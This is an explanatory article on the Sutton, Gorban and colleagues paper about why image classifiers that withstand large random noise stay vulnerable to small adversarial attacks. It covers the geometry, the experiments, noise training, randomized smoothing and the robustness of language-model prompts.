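# How adversarial attacks disrupt seemingly stable classifiers: the paper by Sutton, Gorban and colleagues

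## Classifiers that withstand noise but not attacks

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning system's input that makes the system give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues reported the first such attacks on deep neural networks in 2013, and simple algorithms can now produce them easily. Yet the same networks often still answer correctly when random noise many times larger than the attack is added to the input. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains how a classifier can withstand random noise but remain vulnerable to attacks, and why testing with random noise can miss this vulnerability.

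In one example, Sutton, Gorban and colleagues trained a neural network to tell aeroplanes from cats, and it correctly labelled a photograph of an aeroplane. They then computed an attack that moves no colour value by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person still sees the same aeroplane, but the network's answer changes to "cat". Next they added 2,000 random perturbations to the photograph, one at a time, each about ten times as long as the attack. The answer stayed "aeroplane" in 1,996 cases, although noise of this size can move a single colour value by 0.37. A photograph of a cat gave a similar result.

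### Pictures as points

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The aeroplane photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space of n = 3,072 dimensions. The classifier gives every point in that space a label, which divides the space into regions, and the decision surface is the boundary where the label changes. If each input had only two numbers, the surface would be a curve in a plane. Nobody can picture the surface in 3,072 dimensions, but distances and volumes are still well defined there.

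Changing a picture x means adding a perturbation s to it, which moves the point from x to x + s. An attack succeeds when this move crosses the decision surface. How large the move is depends on the ruler:

- The Euclidean norm, written ‖s‖, is the ordinary length of s: the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- The maximum norm is the largest change that s makes to any single entry.

In high dimensions, a perturbation's maximum norm and Euclidean norm can differ greatly. The attack on the aeroplane has maximum norm 0.05 and Euclidean norm 0.39. If it had changed all 3,072 values by 0.05, its Euclidean norm would have been about 2.8, so it must leave most of the picture almost unchanged. The random perturbations have Euclidean norm 3.92, ten times that of the attack. They are spread over the whole picture, with a typical change of about 0.07 per value.

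Here ε is the distance from an input to the decision surface, and δ is the radius of the ball from which the authors draw random perturbations. In the experiments, they take ε to be the length of the smallest attack they found, which may be larger than the true distance but not smaller. The ratio k = δ/ε compares the size of the noise with that of the attack, and for the aeroplane k = 10.

### Two meanings of "stable"

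Sutton and colleagues define stability in two ways, and whether the aeroplane classifier counts as stable depends on the definition. Both definitions concern an input x and a classifier f with two possible labels.

**Deterministic stability.** The classifier f is t-stable at x if f(x + s) = f(x) for every perturbation s with ‖s‖ ≤ t. If even one such perturbation changes the output, f is not t-stable at x.

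**Probabilistic stability.** This definition uses a probability distribution μ on the perturbations of length at most δ. The classifier f is δ-stable at x with confidence υ if a perturbation s drawn from μ satisfies f(x + s) = f(x) with probability at least υ. In the paper, μ is usually the uniform distribution on the ball of radius δ, so the probability that s falls in any part of the ball is proportional to that part's volume.

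Deterministic stability at size δ implies probabilistic stability at size δ with confidence 1, for any μ. The converse is false, as an example with a single number as input shows. Let x = 0, and let the classifier return 1 for inputs between 0.10 and 0.11 and 0 for all others. Draw s uniformly between −1 and 1. The mislabelled interval has length 0.01 in a range of length 2, so the answer changes with probability 0.005, and the classifier is 1-stable at 0 with confidence 0.995. But adding s = 0.105 always changes the answer. Here too the noise can be up to ten times as large as the smallest attack, and 2,000 random draws would hit the mislabelled interval about ten times. Narrowing the interval can bring the confidence arbitrarily close to 1 without removing the attack.

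In a March 2024 lecture, *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, Sutton (2024) summarizes the point on a slide: "Probabilistic stability does not prevent deterministic instability!"

The one-number classifier is odd because it errs only on a thin sliver of inputs. The paper is interesting because it shows that in high dimensions the region of errors need not be thin. Random noise is just as unlikely to push an input across a flat decision surface, even when everything on the far side is labelled differently.

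### Four features to explain together

Sutton and colleagues call this phenomenon the paradox of apparent stability, and they require a model of it to reproduce four properties together. The classifier must be accurate on unperturbed data. A large random perturbation must have a vanishingly small probability of causing an error on a sampled input. Yet almost every sampled input must be vulnerable to a very small adversarial perturbation, and that perturbation must be easy to compute from the gradient of the loss.

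The loss measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and training is meant to reduce it. Its gradient with respect to the input gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Someone who knows the network can calculate that direction and move the input along it until the label changes, without searching 3,072 dimensions by trial and error.

None of the four is puzzling alone, but it is difficult to explain how the same decision surface can leave typical inputs vulnerable to small attacks and yet rarely produce errors under noise. If the surface were far from all the data, the classifier would be accurate and resist noise, but small attacks would not exist. If the surface were right up against the data, small attacks would exist everywhere, but one would expect noise to cause the same errors.

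### Earlier explanations

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs sit in pockets of extremely low probability which are nonetheless dense, "much like the rational numbers". A number drawn at random from an interval is rational with probability zero, yet there are rationals arbitrarily close to it. A classifier that erred on exactly the rationals would almost never fail a test, but would have an attack next to every input. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rightly objected that nobody had said why a trained network should adopt such a strange rule, and the analogy doesn't explain this.

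Szegedy and colleagues also pointed to large Lipschitz constants. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most L·d. Suppose a network computes a score and switches label when the score crosses a threshold. If the score at x is a distance m from the threshold, no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the label. Networks with smaller constants should therefore be more robust, and researchers still expect this, as in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025). The usual upper bound on L grows exponentially with a network's depth, but it may be pessimistic. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the slopes near a given input can be much gentler than the global constant suggests.

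Sutton and colleagues accept that a large Lipschitz constant L can produce attacks but show that attacks can occur without one. For example, if the score is the first coordinate of the input and the threshold is zero, L is only 1. The classifier is still vulnerable to small attacks wherever the data lie near zero in that coordinate, because m is small there.

Two further accounts concern where the decision surface lies relative to the data. Photographs occupy a thin, roughly sheet-like region of the space of all possible pictures. Tanay and Griffin argue in their boundary-tilting account that a surface can separate the training data well and still lean so close to this sheet that a short step off the sheet crosses the surface. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose in their dimpled manifold hypothesis that training first draws the surface close to the sheet and then makes shallow dents in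 the surface, so that each training picture ends up on the correct side.

The remaining group of explanations starts from volume in high dimension. Shafahi and colleagues used isoperimetric inequalities, which relate the size of a set to the size of its boundary, to find general conditions under which almost every input has an adversarial example. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020), in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a paper that also treats attacks on the model itself, reached a similar conclusion by a shorter route. Suppose that the correctly labelled members of a class A lie in a ball of radius R without dense clumps, and that from any point on the edge of the ball a step of at most Δ reaches a different label. Points deeper than h below the edge form a smaller ball, of radius R − h, whose share of the volume is (1 − h/R)ⁿ. For h equal to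 one per cent of R and n = 3,072, this share is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Nearly all of the class therefore lies within h of the edge, and a step of h + Δ is enough to change the label. In their theorem, the probability that a random input has such an attack is at least

P(A) · max{ν − C(1 − h/R)ⁿ, 0},

where P(A) is the probability that an input belongs to the class, ν is a lower bound on the share of the class that lies in the correctly labelled set, and C limits how densely the data may clump.

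This explains why typical points are vulnerable to attack, but not why classifiers withstand noise. If anything, it makes that robustness more surprising, because if almost every point lies next to the boundary, noise should push many of them across. The contrast between noise and attacks was not new either, since Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard had compared the sizes of random and worst-case perturbations in 2016.

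Sutton and colleagues add a single model from which all four features follow. Its simplest version has two classes of data, each in its own ball, with centres 2ε apart and a flat decision surface midway between them. In high dimension, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. Most points of each class are therefore on the correct side of the surface but only a short step from it. Random noise rarely crosses the surface, because very little of its length points in that one direction. The model also yields universal attacks, in which one perturbation works on many inputs. Sutton and colleagues judge that no earlier framework rigorously explained why resistance to large noise and weakness to small attacks occur together. That seems fair to the explanations above, though they already contained several ingredients of the new model.

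### The authors and the condition on the data

When the paper appeared, Oliver Sutton, Qinghua Zhou, Ivan Tyukin and Alexander Bastounis worked at King's College London, Alexander Gorban at the University of Leicester, and Desmond Higham at the University of Edinburgh. They posted a preprint in September 2023. The journal *Neural Networks* received the manuscript in February 2024 and a revision in June, accepted it on 5 September, and put it online a week later; the printed volume is dated December 2024. The results table in Sutton's March lecture covers three collections of small images. The journal version also has results for ImageNet, whose images have about fifty times as many entries.

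Gorban (1952–2025) was a mathematician who worked on statistical physics, neural networks and, later, the geometry of high-dimensional data. Part of that later work supplies the paper's assumption about how data are distributed. It began as a way to fix individual mistakes of a trained AI system without retraining it. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) proposed a small add-on that recognises the situation behind a mistake and overrides the system there. This is safe only if a simple rule can separate that situation from all the others, and in high dimension a flat cut usually can. *Augmented Artificial Intelligence* (Gorban, Grechuk and Tyukin, 2018) gives an example in which 2.7 million points are drawn independently and uniformly from a 100-dimensional ball. With probability above 0.99, every point can be separated from all the rest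 by a flat cut.

Real data do not fill a ball evenly, so Gorban and his co-authors needed to know how uneven the data could be before the result failed. Their answer was a condition called smeared absolute continuity (SmAC), under which sets of exponentially small volume should not have high probability. For a single independent data point, the condition requires constants α > 0, β between 0 and 1, and γ > 0 that do not depend on n. Whenever a convex set S has at most αⁿ times the volume of the unit ball, the point must fall inside the unit ball and outside S with probability at least 1 − γβⁿ.

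Sutton and colleagues use a simpler version of the 2018 condition. The data of one class lie in a ball of radius r, and their probability density never exceeds A/(Vₙrⁿ), where Vₙ is the volume of the n-dimensional unit ball and A is a constant. Data spread evenly over the ball have density 1/(Vₙrⁿ), so the density can be at most A times the even one, and A = 1 means the data are spread evenly. This version is easier to calculate with but narrower, because A stays fixed as n grows, whereas the 2018 condition allows the factor to grow exponentially with n. Photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible pictures and may well violate the narrower condition. Partly for this reason, the paper also includes a more general model that places no restriction on the distribution of the data.

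## What the image experiments found

In the model with two balls of data, an attacker can easily push an input across the flat decision surface, while random noise almost never does. Sutton and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave this way on four standard image datasets, and whether training with noise removes their vulnerability to attack.

### How the experiments worked

Three of the collections contain small images: CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles), Fashion MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. Sutton, Gorban and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of classes, such as aeroplane and cat, which makes 45 networks for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. These networks are small. Those for CIFAR-10 have six convolutional layers and about 1.3 million parameters, and those for the other two collections have four convolutional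 layers. For the fourth collection, ImageNet, the researchers ran two ready-made networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, on 20,480 images from 1,000 classes. Both designs are about ten years old, and the researchers tested nothing newer.

To attack each correctly classified image, the authors computed the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and moved the image along that direction. They tried 256 equally spaced step lengths between 0 and 5 and recorded the shortest one that changed the label as ε. An image counts as attackable if any of these steps changed its label.

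Each attackable image then received 2,000 random perturbations from a ball of radius kε, for k = 1, 2, 5 and 10. The experiments used one set of 2,000 perturbations, rescaled for each image. An image counts as flipped if even one of the 2,000 changed its label, which is a severe criterion. On ImageNet, a change to any of the other 999 labels counts, even to a very similar class.

### Attacks succeed where larger noise mostly fails

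The table gives results on test images. The first three rows are medians over pairs of neighbouring classes (class 0 against 1, 1 against 2, and so on). The last three columns give the share of attackable images that flipped.

| Images | n | Accuracy | Attackable | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
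| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

For ImageNet the authors give no figures below k = 10, but they report virtually no flips there.

On CIFAR-10, nine in ten correctly classified images can be misclassified through an adversarial attack, but noise twice as long as the attack almost never changes the classification in 2,000 attempts. Noise ten times as long as the attack flips a median of 41% of images at least once across nine pairs of classes. Four of those pairs lie between 6% and 17%, and the other five between 40% and 46%. Across all 45 pairs, the average is 28%, and the results range from 4.7% for deer against horse to 58.8% for dog against truck.

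The running text of Sutton and colleagues' paper understates the share of CIFAR-10 images that can be attacked. It gives averages of 85.0% for training images and 79.5% for test images, but the 45 entries in the paper's table average 90.2% and 89.8%. Even for the most resistant pair of classes, frog and ship, 70% of images can be attacked.

The search allows attacks of length up to 5, so the attack on an "attackable" image is not always tiny, but most are much shorter than 5. The average length on CIFAR-10 test images ranges from 0.35 for cat against dog to 1.47 for automobile against horse. On ImageNet, 93.3% of images have an attack on ResNet50 that changes no colour value by more than 0.1.

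### Training with noise did not remove the attacks

If random noise rarely produces the attacks, adding noise during training may not protect against them. Sutton, Gorban and colleagues tested this on the nine neighbouring pairs of CIFAR-10. They added fresh noise to each training image every time it was used, and none at test time. In one version, the noise on each colour value was uniform between −a and a, with a equal to 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The largest setting is drastic, since colour values run only from 0 to 1. In another version, they drew the noise from balls sized to give about the same typical length, and the results were similar.

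The effect differed between pairs. With a = 1, test accuracy on aeroplane against automobile fell from 96.5% to 84.0%, and the attackable share fell from 86.9% to 74.4%. On automobile against bird, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 88.4%, but the attackable share rose from 86.1% to 98.8%.

These shares are hard to compare, as Sutton and colleagues point out, because accuracy changed too. The attackable share covers only images that the network classifies correctly. The images closest to the decision surface have the shortest attacks and are also the ones a less accurate network is most likely to misclassify. Misclassified images drop out of the calculation, so the attackable share can fall and the average attack can get longer even though no image has become safer.

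One way round the problem is to divide by all test images, and ask how many the network both classifies correctly and defends against the attack. An image that drops out cannot raise this number. For aeroplane against automobile it rose from 12.7% to 21.5%, so the gain there was more than a side effect of lost accuracy. For automobile against bird it fell from 13.5% to 1.1%. The averages over the nine pairs are:

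| Training noise | Test accuracy | Attackable | Correct and not attackable | Average attack length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 93% | 90% | 9.4% | 0.91 |
| a = 0.1 | 92% | 94% | 5.4% | 0.51 |
| a = 0.5 | 89% | 93% | 6.0% | 0.82 |
| a = 1 | 84% | 90% | 7.8% | 1.01 |

None of the three noise levels improved on ordinary training by the measure in the fourth column. Sutton, Gorban and colleagues remark that attacks seem to get longer as the training noise grows. That is true from a = 0.1 upwards, but light noise made the average attack much shorter than the 0.91 for networks trained without noise. Each pair and noise level had only one network, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

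An earlier experiment found more benefit from training with noise than Sutton and colleagues did. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with Gaussian noise and searched for errors with a multi-step attack. Noise training increased the average distance to the nearest error they could find. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, increased that distance more but improved resistance to noise less. The two groups used different networks, noise and attacks, and it is unclear which of these explains the differing results. Sutton and colleagues did not test any adversarially trained networks, so their experiments don't show how such training affects the contrast between the effects of noise and attacks.

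### The measured flip rates are far above the bound

For a flat decision surface at distance ε, Theorem 1 of the paper limits the probability that one random perturbation changes the label to

½ (1 − 1/k²)^(n/2).

At k = 10 and n = 3,072, the bound for each perturbation is about one in ten million. With 2,000 perturbations per image, at most about one image in 5,000 should flip, but a median of 41% of images flipped on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet the bound is around 10⁻³²⁹, yet 2.5% of the images flipped on ResNet50.

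The experiments therefore support the direction of the effect but not the bound's numerical values. Attacks succeed where much larger noise usually fails, and the highest-dimensional images changed class least often. The comparison across dimensions is loose, though, because the ImageNet networks differ from the small ones in design, training and number of classes. Fashion MNIST is even harder to compare with the theorem because Sutton and colleagues copied each grey value into three colour channels, which makes the choice of n unclear. At k = 10, the bound is about one in a hundred if n is 784 but four in a million if n is 2,352.

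The two pictures from the aeroplane-against-cat network show how large the mismatch can be for a single image. At k = 10, 83 of the 2,000 perturbations flipped the classification of the cat and 4 flipped that of the aeroplane. Both counts are far higher than expected under a bound of one in ten million, though neither picture is typical, since about 70% of the attackable images in this pair did not flip at all.

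A formula that Ford and colleagues use makes it possible to work backwards from the flip rate. If noise with standard deviation σ per colour value crosses a flat surface with probability μ, the surface lies at distance

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The cat's noise had length 19.41, which over 3,072 values gives σ = 0.35. A flip rate of 83 in 2,000 corresponds to 1.73 standard deviations, so a flat surface would have to be at distance 0.6. The attack on the cat had length 1.94, three times as much. For the aeroplane the same calculation gives 0.2, against an attack of 0.39.

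Either the attack overstates the distance to the surface, or the surface is not flat.

The attack length ε can overstate an image's distance to the decision surface, because the attack follows one gradient in a straight line, which may not lead to the nearest point. In some cases ε was certainly too large. Noise at k = 1 is no longer than the attack, so it could not change any label if ε were the true distance, yet it flipped about four test images in bird against cat and 1.8% of the attackable test images in one pair of traffic signs. The step lengths are also about 0.02 apart, which is coarse for images very close to the surface.

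On CIFAR-10 at k = 10, an image has an even chance of at least one flip in 2,000 attempts if a flat surface lies about 0.6ε from it. An error that made attacks 1.6 times as long as necessary would therefore be enough to explain much of the 41%.

**A curved surface.** In high dimension, random noise moves an image almost entirely parallel to the nearest part of the surface. If the surface bends towards the image, this sideways movement brings the image closer to it. For a surface that curves equally in all directions with radius R, the cat's noise shrinks the gap by about 19.41²/(2R). A radius of about 140 would reduce the gap from 1.94 to 0.6. This curve is very gentle, bending by less than 0.02 over a sideways distance of 2, about the length of the attack.

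Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already shown in *Robustness of classifiers* that a step in a random direction must typically be about √n times as long as the shortest attack to reach the surface, which is 55 times for CIFAR-10. Their proof for curved surfaces requires the curvature multiplied by the distance to be at most 0.2/n. For the cat, this means a radius of curvature of at least 30,000, so a radius of 140 is far outside the theorem's range. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that one network's decision surface near a single image is strongly curved in some slices and flat in others.

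The CIFAR-10 tables contain a further hint of curvature. For a flat surface at distance ε, the flip rate depends only on k and n, so attack length should not matter. But in the eleven pairs with an average attack length of 0.70 or less, an average of 12% of test images flipped at k = 10, compared with 33% in the other 34 pairs. Longer attacks come with longer noise, which moves the image further sideways, where a surface that curves towards it would be closer. However, the same pattern would appear if a single gradient pointed to the surface less accurately over longer distances.

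A stronger attack that recomputes the gradient at every step and searches for the shortest successful perturbation would help to tell the two explanations apart. If it found an attack on the cat of length 0.6, a flat surface would account for the flips, but if the shortest attack was still near 1.9, curvature would be the more likely cause.

Ford and colleagues made a similar comparison on their own networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes 1% errors, calculated how far away a flat surface would have to be to produce that error rate, and searched for the nearest error with their multi-step attack. For most images, the nearest error found was close to the predicted distance. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. An overstated distance is therefore the more likely explanation for much of the mismatch in the 2024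 experiments. But even a multi-step attack gives only an upper limit on the distance. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the predicted distance was 0.246. An attack aimed at a particular wrong label found an error at 0.189, and an attack that allowed any wrong label found one at 0.024.

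## What this means for testing robustness

Sutton and colleagues conclude that a network can pass a random-noise test and still be easy to attack, and that the number of noise samples needed to find such a weakness can grow exponentially with the dimension n. They also conclude that adding noise to the training data gives little protection, so developers need adversarial training instead.

The experiments by Sutton, Gorban and colleagues support their conclusion about noise tests. The number of noise samples needed grows exponentially with dimension only if the length of the noise stays a fixed multiple k of the attack's length. Their recommendation of adversarial training goes beyond their evidence, because they didn't test any networks trained that way.

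### How much noise it takes

Suppose that a flat decision surface lies at distance ε from an image. Only the part of a perturbation that points straight at the surface brings the image closer to it. A random perturbation of length δ spreads over n directions, so its component in any one of them is typically about δ/√n. In high dimension this component closely follows a normal distribution, and the label changes when the component exceeds ε. With δ = kε, this happens with probability of about

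Φ(−√n/k).

If k stays at 10 while n grows, this probability shrinks exponentially, in line with Theorem 1. It stays constant if k grows in proportion to √n. At k = √n, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet, the probability is Φ(−1), or about 16%.

The change between these two cases is abrupt. For CIFAR-10 images, noise crosses a flat surface about once in 70 million attempts at k = 10, once in 360 at k = 20, and once in six at k = 55. Doubling the noise from k = 10 therefore makes an impractical search feasible with a few hundred samples.

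The √n relation goes back to the 2016 work of Fawzi and colleagues. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018), Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi proved the same scaling for uniform and Gaussian noise when a linear classifier has randomly chosen weights. Sutton and colleagues briefly acknowledge that noise with a fixed maximum norm has a Euclidean length that grows as √n, and that this affects their result. A tester who changes every colour value by up to a fixed amount therefore uses a larger k on larger images.

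However, large noise can obscure the picture so much that a changed label is no longer an error. At k = √n, the typical change to each colour value equals ε. The average attack on the nine neighbouring CIFAR-10 pairs had length 0.91, so the matching noise would change a typical colour value by nearly its full range. Noise tests work best on images with very short attacks, where fairly mild noise is enough.

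Perturbations that are only partly random can succeed at much smaller sizes than fully random ones. Fawzi and colleagues also picked m random directions and searched for the shortest successful perturbation that combines them. This reduces the required length from √n to about √(n/m) times that of the shortest attack. With m equal to 1% of n, or about 31 directions for CIFAR-10, the factor is 10. They tested this on four networks, with m ranging from n down to n/100, and the average lengths were within 10% of the prediction.

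### What errors under noise reveal

Ford and colleagues start from the same geometry but recommend noise tests, arguing that the error rate under noise predicts the distance to the nearest error. If a linear classifier makes 1% errors under noise with σ = 0.1 per colour value, the nearest error is at distance 0.23 by the formula from the previous section. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a length of about 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original image than the noisy images are.

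The two views are compatible because they concern different amounts of noise. Sutton and colleagues keep k fixed and see fewer errors as n grows, while Ford and colleagues increase the noise until errors appear. For a flat surface, an error rate of 1% requires k = √n/2.33, which is about 24 for CIFAR-10 and 167 for ImageNet. A few thousand samples can measure that rate for either dataset, so the need for exponentially many samples comes from using too little noise.

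The prediction depends on the surface being roughly flat between the clean image and the noisy ones. The panda in the previous section was one exception. Ford and colleagues report another, in which adversarial training made a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, more resistant to small attacks but no more accurate under noise.

They also use a theorem about the noisy images that makes no assumption about the surface. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that distance is again 0.23. The theorem gives no such limit for the clean picture, which is at the centre of the noise and is not a typical noisy copy.

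Noise tests are more useful for rejecting a defence than for approving one. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences made gradients useless to an attacker without removing the errors. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have given reason to doubt them. Good accuracy under noise is much weaker evidence that a defence works, as Sutton and colleagues say.

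How much to worry about a classifier that passes a noise test also depends on how common nearby attacks are. Sutton and colleagues proved that they are typical in a simplified model. Theorists have since proved similar results for convolutional networks, the kind used in the image experiments, but with random, untrained weights. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, showed that such networks very probably have an adversarial example near any given input. The result covers networks of any fixed depth with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, but the proof doesn't show how to find the adversarial example.

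Daniely and Mehalel (2026) showed in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, for typical inputs x, one gradient step of length on the order of ‖x‖/√n changes the answer with probability at least 0.95. Their proof requires a fixed depth and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Neither result covers trained networks, so the evidence that trained networks are vulnerable on typical inputs still comes mainly from experiments.

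### Certifying a vote with noise

Sutton and colleagues extend their criticism to algorithms that use random noise to defend against attacks or to certify that a classifier resists them. Such algorithms, they argue, would need exponentially many samples to find even one that changes the label. This objection does not fit randomised smoothing, the method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It doesn't search for a changed label. It counts how often the noisy copies agree, and works as follows:

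1. Choose a noise level σ, and usually train the network on images with that noise.
2. For a new image, classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the answer.
3. Classify a large fresh batch and count how many copies receive that label.
4. From the count, compute p, a lower confidence bound on the label's true share of the votes.
5. If p is above one half, certify the answer against every perturbation with Euclidean norm below σΦ⁻¹(p).

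Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give the same radius for the case of two labels. The reasoning behind it is geometric. When an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the winning label may lose votes. It loses the most if a flat surface at right angles to the movement separates it from the other labels. Even then, its share is still at least

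Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p). This radius equals the distance in Ford and colleagues' formula, with 1 − p as the error rate. Ford and colleagues had to assume a flat surface, whereas here a flat surface is simply the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any network.

Suppose that all 100,000 noisy copies agree and the tester wants 99.9% confidence. The lower bound p solves p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, which gives p = 0.99993 and a radius of about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25, the certificate covers attacks up to length 0.95. This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at this noise level and confidence, and it does not depend on the dimension n.

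The certificate applies to the vote, but a much smaller perturbation of the clean image may still change the original network's output in a single run. The guarantee therefore requires deploying the vote, which runs the network many times for each image.

The formula also shows how an image can keep its label in every test with large random noise and still be vulnerable to a much smaller attack. Gaussian noise with typical length 10ε has σ = 10ε/√n. If 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, the certified radius is 0.69ε for CIFAR-10 and 0.10ε for ImageNet. Both are shorter than ε, so the certificate does not rule out an attack of length ε.

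More samples extend the certified radius very slowly. Doubling it from 3.8σ to 7.6σ would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ noisy copies, all classified the same way. In practice, a larger radius requires a larger σ, and heavier noise makes the network less accurate. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15 and measured 77.5% accuracy on test images with the same noise, while an ordinary network reached 95% on clean images. A majority vote over many noisy copies may be somewhat more accurate than classifying a single copy, but at this noise level 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.57.

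Higher dimension weakens smoothing's guarantee when it has to be in the maximum norm. A perturbation that changes all n values by a has Euclidean norm a√n, so Hong and colleagues divide the Gaussian radius by √n to get a maximum-norm guarantee. A radius of 0.95 then covers changes of up to 0.017 per value on CIFAR-10 but only 0.0025 on ImageNet, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

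The attack on the aeroplane changed colour values by up to 0.05. Certifying against all changes of that size with 100,000 samples would require a noise level σ of at least 0.73 on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is about five times the full range of a colour value, and no network could recognise anything in images that noisy. Hong and colleagues reduce the loss of accuracy by giving each pixel its own noise level, which raised certified accuracy at large radii by up to 182.6% relative to earlier methods.

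### Random changes to prompts

In language models, random changes can do a lot of harm. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) tested prompt changes that leave the meaning intact. Two of them, Qinghua Zhou and Ivan Tyukin, also worked on the 2024 paper about image classifiers.

They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and classification tasks in which the first generated token gives the answer. One set of changes altered the format of the prompt template, and the other altered the text with typing errors, markup and confusing or invisible Unicode characters. For each task they took 200 examples and made 200 random variants of each. The table shows the average drop in balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, compared with unchanged prompts.

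| Model | Format changes | Text changes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% | 21.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 17.9% | 2.8% |

These averages overstate the harm to expect on an arbitrary task. Zhou and colleagues kept only the nine tasks on which the changes had lowered performance by more than 1% and the model scored at least 70% on unchanged prompts. Results for individual combinations of task and model ranged from a 0.5% improvement to a 62.2% drop.

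Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast with the image experiments to dimension. Within each task, the language models' internal features varied mainly along four or five directions, called principal components. With so few directions, random noise is more likely to cross the decision boundary. In five dimensions, noise drawn uniformly from a ball whose radius is ten times the distance to a flat boundary crosses it about 41% of the time.

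This is plausible, but only if the prompt changes move the features mainly along those same few directions. If the movement were spread over thousands of other directions, most of it would still not bring the features closer to the surface. Zhou and colleagues did not test the explanation by varying the dimension.

Their main result suggests that a consistent shift in a model's outputs is another cause. Random prompt changes often moved the outputs in a consistent direction, whereas the noise in the image experiments had no preferred direction. When they estimated this shift for each input and subtracted it, they recovered between 20% and 93% of the lost performance on average, depending on the model and the type of change. The correction lowered accuracy on unchanged prompts by 1% to 16%. A consistent shift can push many inputs towards the same wrong answer even in high dimension, so low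 dimension may be only part of the explanation.

### How researchers test robustness now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers use three main kinds of test against deliberate attacks.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adaptive attack | An input has a successful attack of the size found | That no attack exists, if the search fails |
| Formal verification | No perturbation up to a given size changes the network's answer | Whether an attack exists, if the verifier reaches no verdict |
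| Smoothing certificate | No perturbation up to a computed size changes the vote, at a chosen confidence | That the original network resists attacks |

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes whether a weakness exists from whether a given procedure can find it. Sutton and colleagues used a single-gradient attack, which is weak by current standards, and stronger attacks could only raise the share of images they found to be attackable.

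Stronger attacks are also a reason to be cautious about adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that adversarially trained networks often fall short against stronger or adaptive attacks and are hard to verify formally. They may also become less robust in other ways. On images with severely altered contrast, Ford and colleagues measured 55.3% accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and 85.7% for an ordinary one. In their experiments, adversarial training did move errors further from the inputs than noise training, so it remains a sensible defence, though it doesn't guarantee robustness.

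Formal verification can give a guarantee for the network itself. A simple verifier starts with the range of values that each pixel may take and calculates the resulting range after every layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no attack of that size exists. The calculated ranges are usually too wide, so the verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Complete verifiers compute exact answers, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially. Melis and colleagues describe a compromise called certified training, which makes networks easier to verify but often less accurate on clean images.

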